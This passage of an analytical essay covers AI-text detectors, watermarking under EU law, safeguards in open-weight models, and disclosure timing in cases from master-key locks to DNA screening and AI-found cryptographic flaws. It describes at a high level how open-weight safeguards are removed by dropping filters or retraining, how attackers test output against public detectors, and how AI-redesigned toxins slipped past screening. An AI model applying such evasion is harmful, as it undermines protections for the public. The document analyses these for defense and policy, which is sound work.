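Against the largest generator, the Grover detector with 355 million parameters beat a GPT-2 detector of the same size by about 9 percentage points. The largest Grover detector did another 12 points better, so more than half of its lead over the GPT-2 detector came from its larger size.

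The table also shows that Grover was less accurate at detecting text from a generator larger than itself. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers expected serious adversaries to train their own, larger models. The largest Grover had cost only about $35,000 to train. If Zellers was right, releasing Grover gave those adversaries little they couldn't get anyway, which supports release. But the detector would also have been less accurate against the models they built.

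Another experiment gives better support for releasing a generator. Zellers and colleagues trained a detector on at most a few hundred articles from the largest Grover, as might happen when a new propaganda site appears. The detector did no better than guessing, but its accuracy rose to about 78% when they added articles from the next-largest Grover. Defenders who have a similar generator can prepare for one they have barely seen.

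However, the detector needed only the generator's articles, which a developer can publish while keeping the generator private, as OpenAI had done in May. Zellers reasonably objected that researchers also need to study new subjects and settings, which fixed samples don't allow. Zellers also thought that even an online interface to the model would either fail to prevent misuse or hold back work on defenses.

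The team published the smaller versions of Grover and at first gave the largest only to researchers who applied, including more than 30 teams. Several months later it made the largest version public, according to Shevlane and Dafoe. Zellers had called the screening of applicants far from ideal and wanted the field to agree on rules, including one against releasing attacks too early without defenses.

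### What became of the two claims

OpenAI's research partly contradicted the claim that a generator is its own best detector. RoBERTa is not designed to generate text, yet a detector built on it was consistently better at recognizing GPT-2's output than one built on a GPT-2 model of similar size. The original claim came from a team that studied a different generator, so each result may be right for the generator tested. But defenders evidently don't always need the generator to build a good detector.

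Grover's accuracy also fell when people adapted the generator. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of OpenAI's partners, trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing, and Grover missed most of the adapted model's output. It still almost never flagged human writing, and the researchers argued that even one or two flagged texts in a hundred would be grounds for suspecting an account. A hypothetical detector that flags 2% of machine-written articles and 0.1% of human ones would flag about ten of 500 articles from a machine-run site, but probably none or one of 500 from a newspaper. A platform could therefore use the detector to help judge a source, even though it is nearly useless for judging a single article.

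Accounts conflict on how well Grover detects fake product reviews. Solaiman and colleagues report that Adelani and colleagues used Grover to detect fake Amazon reviews with up to 97% accuracy. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) cites Adelani and colleagues as finding that Grover and GPT-2 could not detect fake reviews accurately. Both descriptions could be fair, since 97% was their best result, but quoting that figure as Grover's usual accuracy would be a mistake.

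OpenAI's claim that the delay gave society time to adapt is harder to test. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 before OpenAI released its largest one, partly to show that withholding it was futile. A student at the Technical University of Munich also reproduced the model but decided not to publish it. The delay therefore hindered, at most, people who could not build or obtain a copy, and only for a few months.

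OpenAI found little interest in misusing GPT-2, so the harm in 2019 may have been small whether it withheld the model, released it alone or released it with a detector. If so, the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the detector worked or that the delay was unnecessary, and it is weak evidence about models that many people want to misuse.

### A detector for text from any model

Both 2019 detectors mainly had to recognize text from one family of models. On January 31, 2023, OpenAI released a classifier meant to recognize text from many developers' models. In OpenAI's own results on a "challenge set" of English texts, quoted in The FPS Review's *OpenAI Shelves AI Classifier for “Low Rate of Accuracy”*, the classifier correctly flagged 26% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it on July 20 because of its low accuracy, according to a note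 added to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

These results are not directly comparable with the 95% for GPT-2, since the newer classifier had a harder task and may have faced harder texts. But they are poor enough that using the classifier to judge individuals is dangerous. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. At these error rates, the classifier would flag 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the human ones, so about three quarters of the accused students would be innocent. If AI had written half of the essays, about a quarter of the accused would be innocent.

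Even a detector with 95% accuracy can raise mostly false alarms when machine-written text is rare. Suppose it misclassifies 5% of human texts and 5% of machine texts. If 1% of 10,000 articles are machine-written, it correctly flags 95 machine-written articles and wrongly flags 495 human-written ones, so 84% of its alarms are false. Developers usually test detectors on equal numbers of human and machine texts, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and you can't tell from accuracy on such a test how many alarms will be false in practice.

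### How detectors differ from patches

A detector leaves the generator as capable as before, whereas a patch removes the flaw. If a platform removes one machine-written article, the attacker can produce another with almost no effort.

Someone also has to run the detector on each new item and decide what to do, and that person usually isn't the reader whom the fake would mislead. Zellers and colleagues suggested that platforms scan news articles automatically, as YouTube scans uploaded videos for pornography, and have people check the results to avoid removing real news. A few platforms can protect a very large number of readers this way, which is easier than getting every owner to install a patch. But the platforms have to pay for the scanning and handle complaints from people they wrongly accuse.

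A detector from 2019 now has to identify text from much better generators, whereas a patch for a 2017 Windows flaw still removes that flaw. Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors trained on smaller models did worse on text from larger ones, and they expected text to become harder to detect as models grew. If a model could match human writing exactly, no detector could tell the two apart from the words alone. Solaiman and colleagues therefore thought platforms would still need other clues, such as how quickly a user writes and how many accounts share an internet address.

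These differences weaken the comparison people made in 2019 between AI models and software. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI's delay by saying that such models weren't dangerous. When Salesforce released its own model, Socher accepted that there were dangers but argued that they called for openness, as in information security.

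A detector can still help people judge whether a text is machine-written. Solaiman and colleagues cite a test in which GLTR, a tool that highlights how predictable each word in a text is, raised untrained people's accuracy at spotting machine-written text from 54% to 72%. That is too low to justify punishing a student, but it may be enough to help an editor decide which articles to investigate.

### Watermarks and provenance labels

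Developers can make their models' output easier to recognize by marking it when it is generated. A provenance label is information attached to a file, such as a signed statement that AI produced the image. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern hidden in the content itself. The detector then checks for the mark rather than for a style that a person might share.

AI-generated content carries a mark only if the generator's developer adds one, so a missing mark does not prove that a person made the content. Marks can also disappear when people edit or share files. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) concludes that no single marking technique is good enough for most content. It generally calls for developers to put both a signed label and an invisible watermark on images, audio and video.

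Text is harder to mark. Plain text cannot carry a label, so the code calls only for a watermark. The code exempts very short texts, and its drafters accept that watermarks may be less reliable in text than in other content. They also made detectors that work without a mark optional, because they did not consider such detectors mature enough to meet the law's requirements. These include successors to the detectors that OpenAI and Grover's developers released in 2019.

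It is hard to know how well competing watermarks work because, until recognized tests exist, the code lets developers demonstrate compliance through their own documented tests. A developer may therefore report a low error rate because it tested easier content or applied less editing, not because its watermark is better.

Even a perfect detector helps viewers only if the mark survives and someone checks it. The code merely encourages developers to get their detectors built into platforms and search engines, and to preserve labels on any such services they run themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of AI-generated images start with a mark, the mark survives on half of those, and platforms check and display half of the surviving marks. Viewers would then see a notice on 20% of AI-generated images, and improving the detector would do little for the other 80%. This gap resembles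 the patch gap, except that viewers can't close it by installing anything.

### Public and restricted detectors

Attackers can test their output against a public detector, which Shevlane and Dafoe consider one reason not to make detectors freely available. Grover's detector could learn to catch the articles it had missed, but only with many new examples. An organization that keeps collecting examples can therefore recover some of the lost accuracy, unlike someone who never updates their downloaded copy.

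Restricting access makes this kind of testing harder, but it also means that fewer people can check what they see. Suppose a restricted detector catches 80% of AI-generated items and its users check 5% of all items. It catches 4% overall. A public detector whose users check 30% of items catches 12%, even if attackers' testing reduces its accuracy to 40%. (These numbers are invented too, and real attackers might reduce the accuracy further.)

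Restricting access to a detector makes the most sense when a few organizations can check content for everyone. Large platforms with private access could scan every upload, reaching more people than a public tool that users must remember to open. Restricted access works less well for teachers, local newspapers and others who have to make their own judgments, although they are also the people an unreliable detector is most likely to mislead.

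The EU code generally requires developers to let the public use a system's detector if the general public may see the system's output. Access is normally free, but developers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. For text watermarks, developers may limit access to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and authorities. The code justifies this limit by the risk of misleading results, not the risk of evasion, and developers must lift the limit once more reliable detectors become standard.

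Privacy also conflicts with security. Developers must delete submitted content as soon as they have checked it, which protects a journalist with a sensitive photograph but makes it harder to notice someone submitting many variations of the same image to see which ones pass. Developers can keep minimal traffic logs to prevent abuse, so they may still notice an unusual number of requests.

People are also unlikely to try a dozen detectors on every picture. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the code's compatibility rules are meant to let people verify content without running each developer's detector. That could increase adoption more than making any one detector slightly more accurate.

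### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The methods must be effective, compatible with one another, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. This duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers until December 2 to comply for systems on the market before August 2.

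Since August 2, organizations that use these systems have had separate duties to label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Special rules apply to satire, art, and text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on July 20, define the scope of these duties. The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

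The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary way to meet these duties. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board judged the code adequate in July. Signing it does not conclusively prove compliance, and a provider can use other methods if they meet the law's requirements. The last marking deadline has only just passed, so it is too early to judge how much of the AI-generated content people see carries a working mark.

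The duties will probably work best for companies that intend to obey the law and for users who don't try to hide that they used those companies' tools. Someone running a private generator for fraud has no reason to add a mark. Marking most honest content could make unmarked fakes more believable if people come to treat a missing mark as evidence that something is real.

### Safeguards in open-weight models

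The developer of an open-weight model can supply a separate filter with it, as Meta has done with Llama Guard, a model that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. A company that builds a homework assistant on an open-weight model can use the filter to stop its customers from getting dangerous instructions, without developing one itself. But an attacker who runs the model privately can leave the filter out. Even honest hosts may not use a filter, or it may fail to recognize an attack. None of the hosts Epoch AI used blocked its attacks on Firefox.

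Other safeguards are part of the model. Developers can train it to refuse certain requests, or remove dangerous material from its training data so that it learns less about the subject. Every downloaded copy includes these safeguards, and getting around them takes more than switching off a filter. But people with the weights can train the model further. The Middlebury researchers did this with extremist writing, and GPT-2 picked up the ideology relatively quickly. Their result shows that a developer cannot permanently set a model's behavior before releasing it, but it does not measure how long a modern safeguard would last, because GPT-2 had no refusal training to overcome.

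Watermarks and labels face similar problems. The EU code encourages developers to build watermarking into the model, so that businesses using it don't have to add their own. Developers of open-source models need only advise users not to remove labels, while other developers must prohibit removal in their terms or documentation. According to the code, it may be impossible to keep the key for signing labels secret when a model runs on someone's own computer. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that Article 50 applies to certain AI systems but not explicitly to general-purpose models. If a developer publishes only weights, the duty to mark the output may therefore fall mainly on whoever builds a product from them.

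Since December 2, 2026, the European Union has gone beyond marking and banned the sale or release of systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers other systems that could foreseeably and repeatably produce such material if their providers have not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Providers must allow for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards "without significant technical modification". This suggests that a filter anyone can switch off would often not be enough, but a safeguard that only extensive retraining can remove might be.

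The ban also applies to people who use a system to make this material, even if they had to disable its safeguards first. If people find a way around the safeguards after release, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable for how it distributed the system. This includes providers that released their systems as open source. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who want to misuse the old one can keep their copies.

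## Spreading the defense before publishing the finding

Researchers can't take back a published finding, just as developers can't take back an open-weight model after release. Some researchers therefore try to get a defense into use before they publish. Whether that works depends largely on how long the defense takes to spread, which can range from a day to decades if we include defenses other than ordinary software patches.

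### Master-key locks

The researcher in Shevlane and Dafoe's example of master-key locks was Matt Blaze of AT&T Labs. By the fall of 2002, he had found that someone with the key to a single lock in a typical master-key system could make a key to every lock in it. He spent the next few months quietly telling locksmiths, police and security specialists. He then warned the public in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003). By then there was some evidence that criminals were sharing the details, and Blaze thought a warning would do more good than harm.

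This resembles coordinated disclosure, except that there was no fix to distribute. An owner who didn't want to give up master keys could divide a large system into several smaller ones, so that a copied key opened fewer doors, or buy one of the few designs that resisted the attack.

No reasonable delay would have let most owners act first. Suppose owners replace their locks every 20 years. Fewer than 2% would have new locks after a four-month head start, and only 10% would after two years. Publication could do more to change what owners bought next. In a second essay, *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) complained that better designs had failed in the market while customers unaware of the risk kept buying weaker ones.

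After the New York Times covered the research, angry locksmiths wrote to Blaze, most of them saying both that everyone already knew about the method and that it was much too dangerous to publish. These objections can both be right if "everyone" means locksmiths, though Blaze thought they canceled each other out. Robert Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, wrote on a security mailing list that anyone who had taken the trade association's course on master keys knew the method. Most tenants and petty thieves had not taken that course. FacilitiesNet's *Key Control Gains New Urgency*, written for building managers, described the method as a former trade secret that was now available to the public.

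The best argument against the locksmiths is their own claim that they already knew. People told Blaze that the industry had known for more than 50 years without warning its customers. If so, locksmiths had far more time than any software vendor gets, and without a deadline they did nothing.

Bram Cohen, a programmer, raised a better objection in a reply to *Keep it secret, stupid!* (Cohen, 2003). He asked whether Blaze had compared the cost of making different locks more secure, or had any information on how people break into buildings. If burglars mostly force doors, neither the publication nor better locks would change much. Blaze's fact sheet and essay contain no figures on burglary, so they can't establish that the warning reduced harm, but they make a good case that owners were entitled to know what they were buying.

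A participant in another mailing-list discussion objected that a software mindset doesn't apply to physical security. That is true of the fix, since a lock has to be physically replaced. But owners of physical systems also buy products, and a defense that spreads slowly will never start to spread if buyers don't know they need it.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order often use software to check whether a customer's sequence resembles one from a toxin or a dangerous virus. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI to redesign the toxin ricin on a computer, then sent the sequences to four DNA companies to test their screening software. Almost all the sequences passed, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council held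 up their paper and told them they probably shouldn't distribute it.

A larger group then spent ten months quietly developing a better filter. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that the group distributed this "patch" to DNA companies worldwide before publishing in Science on October 2, 2025, two years after the workshop. In the Science paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested the filters against AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. They used about 76,000 designs based on 72 proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The original filters caught nearly all the natural proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones.

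News reports differ on what share of AI-designed toxins still passed screening after the patch. Science News puts it at about 3%. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that average detection rose to 72%, so 28% passed, but that the filters caught nearly all of the most hazardous designs. The 3% probably refers to those designs and the 28% to all the designs. The lower figure is more relevant to safety because a toxin that doesn't work is harmless. But Wittmann and colleagues used software to predict which designs would work, and did not make the proteins.

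It is less clear how many DNA companies use the improved filters. eWeek reports that most makers of screening software issued upgrades, and Microsoft's account describes their worldwide distribution but not how many companies installed them. Some companies don't screen orders at all. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) still described most screening as voluntary and uneven. Because customers can choose where to order, an average across companies would overstate the protection. A law requiring every company to screen might now do more good than another improvement to the best filters.

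Where DNA companies do screen orders, the defense spreads easily. A few software makers update their tools, the companies install the updates, and customers don't have to do anything. This made it realistic to wait for the patch before publishing, which it would not have been for locks.

Waiting also seems to have done little harm. The design tools were already public, so an attacker could have discovered the weakness during those two years. But James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company, told Science News that orders for concerning proteins very rarely trigger an alarm. If few people try to order such proteins, a delay puts the public at less risk than it would with a flaw in a popular web server. Rare alarms are imperfect evidence, though, because the old filters would have missed anyone who used this method successfully.

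Some of the team later gave four patched tools a harder test, described in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Two performed well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The researchers also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that current design tools may not be good enough to get working proteins past the patched filters. They expect the filters to become less effective as design tools improve, so the patch will need replacing.

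Wittmann and colleagues published their conclusions but restricted access to the detailed data, which researchers can apply for through IBBIS, a biosecurity organization in Geneva. The paper also identifies the four tools only by number, so that an attacker can't learn which is weakest. This also prevents DNA companies from learning which is best, even though the tools differed considerably.

### HAWK and 1024-bit RSA

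Three cases from 2026 come from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private and authentic. In the first, nobody depended on the flawed system yet.

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers intended it to withstand attacks from quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use if they become powerful enough. In May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK among the schemes the agency was still considering as a US standard.

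HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the cost at about $100,000. The attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack but were much weaker than their designers had believed.

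Anthropic told the designers in June and published everything, including demonstration code, on July 28. A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), an industry newsletter. (They had known for at least four weeks, so they did not have to evaluate the attack overnight.)

No one was using HAWK yet, so withdrawing it protected every potential user at once. Publishing the finding in full therefore gave attackers no targets, and it let other cryptographers check the work and look for similar problems elsewhere. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains that larger keys could have repaired HAWK, but that its efficiency was the main reason to want it. Green also notes that the attack combined well-known tools and needed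 no fundamentally new mathematics. Someone else could therefore have found it, perhaps after websites had started using HAWK.

In November, Google DeepMind announced weaknesses in RSA, a widely used, decades-old method of encryption and digital signature. Longer RSA keys are harder to break. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit keys and to factor the keys themselves. Keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure.

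Here most of the defense had spread before the discovery. Owners who had already moved to longer keys needed to do nothing, and the announcement gave the rest another reason to move. The announcement could still harm owners of old equipment that can't use longer keys, whose position is much like that of hospitals with unsupported scanners. But shorter keys were already known to be weak, so withholding the finding would have protected these owners only from attackers who hadn't worked out the more efficient methods themselves.

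### A warning without details

In July, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if AI found a flaw in cryptography that people already relied on. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

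The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the new methods meant to withstand quantum computers. They urged everyone to move to those standards sooner.

Much of this was already public. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes rumors in late November that a company had broken RSA with 2048-bit keys. On December 2 the NSA told owners of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had reported to the government. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Eight large technology companies supported the call, and British officials confirmed a new discovery affecting cryptography in current use. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare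 had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other main family of older public-key methods. The Financial Times later reported that the findings do not break 2048-bit RSA.

Attackers learned from all this that there was something to find. That can matter a lot to someone deciding whether to pay for a search. Suppose each attempt costs $100,000, about what the HAWK attack cost. If an attacker thinks an attempt has a 2% chance of success, the expected cost of finding a weakness is $5 million. If the news persuades the attacker that the chance is really 20%, the expected cost falls to $500,000. (Only the cost of an attempt comes from a real case.)

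They also learned roughly where to look. In August, a similarly vague hint had been enough for Madhavapeddy's agents to find a software flaw. But "RSA or elliptic curves" covers a vast body of mathematics that experts have studied for decades, so this hint probably saves much less work. An attacker would also need a model comparable to the unreleased ones that made the discoveries. For now, the hint is most useful to governments and rival AI developers, but it will become useful to more people as public models improve.

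Defenders learned that they should move quickly but not which of their systems to move first, information that a bank with thousands of systems could use. Independent cryptographers also could not check the finding as they had checked HAWK.

Still, withholding the details hurts defenders less here than with most software flaws, because the remedy doesn't depend on them. NIST's standards use different mathematics, so adopting them replaces the vulnerable method, whatever the weakness is. Cryptographers had designed the standards to resist quantum computers before anyone reported these weaknesses, so comparing the old and new methods doesn't reveal the flaw the way patch diffing can.

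Officials could perhaps have disclosed even less. They were already recommending the same move because of quantum computers, and could have pressed harder for it without mentioning AI. That would have given attackers no new information, but it might not have persuaded owners to change plans that ran for several more years. By December 5 the existence of a discovery was no longer secret, so the joint statement probably helped attackers very little. The NSA's announcement three days earlier is harder to judge, since it gave official support to rumors.

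The vagueness caused problems of its own. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and a US official felt it necessary to assure people that nobody was draining bank accounts and that they didn't need to hoard food. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the joint statement as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse. A clearer first announcement could have included that reassurance without revealing any technical details.

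It also matters who receives the details. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and it kept EternalBlue secret for years. Its public call for faster migration is good evidence that it takes defense seriously this time, but it could still use the weaknesses against people who haven't migrated. Foreign owners have to rely on a warning from a government that may benefit if they are slow.

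Keeping the weaknesses entirely secret would also have been risky. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months of each other. They didn't say whether they had found the same ones, but if they had, the chance of rediscovery that Rescorla describes is probably high. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

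### Moving to post-quantum standards

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. Both companies are wealthy and know exactly what the weaknesses are, so their schedule is probably much faster than most organizations can manage. The NSA's existing plan, CNSA 2.0, includes a January 1 deadline for US national security systems (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

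An owner often can't switch to the new method alone, because both ends of a connection have to support it. If 80% of browsers and 50% of websites supported it, and the two were unrelated, only 40% of visits would use it. Equipment with built-in cryptography may also need replacement or an update from its maker.

Even a completed move doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. Suppose they get a working method five years from now, and a hospital's records have to stay private for ten years. If the hospital takes four years to move, four more years of its traffic will be exposed, compared with one more year if it moves within a year. In either case, attackers could also read any traffic they recorded during the past five years. If the information were sensitive for only two years,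 moving within a year would mean that nothing attackers could read was still sensitive. A completed move does prevent forged signatures, because a forgery works only if the recipient still accepts the old method.

The urgency therefore depends on what a system protects. Hospitals and embassies have more reason to hurry than a shop whose payment details soon expire. For the same reason, a public warning can reduce harm well before any attack is practical, which is rarely true of a warning about a software flaw with no known attack.

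Rushing to newer mathematics carries some risk. On November 30, five days before the joint statement, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered it impractical, and the joint statement describes the newly disclosed weaknesses as unrelated to that work. But HAWK had also looked sound for two years. Green argued in July that researchers have not studied any of the main public-key problems, especially the newer ones, enough to rule out better attacks.

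Green also thought the middle of a migration was the best time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because organizations are already replacing their old methods and can still change which new ones they choose. That helps only if they can change again later, an ability known as crypto-agility. Otto describes it as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. An organization that permanently builds a new method into its equipment in 2027 could face another slow replacement if someone finds a weakness in that method.
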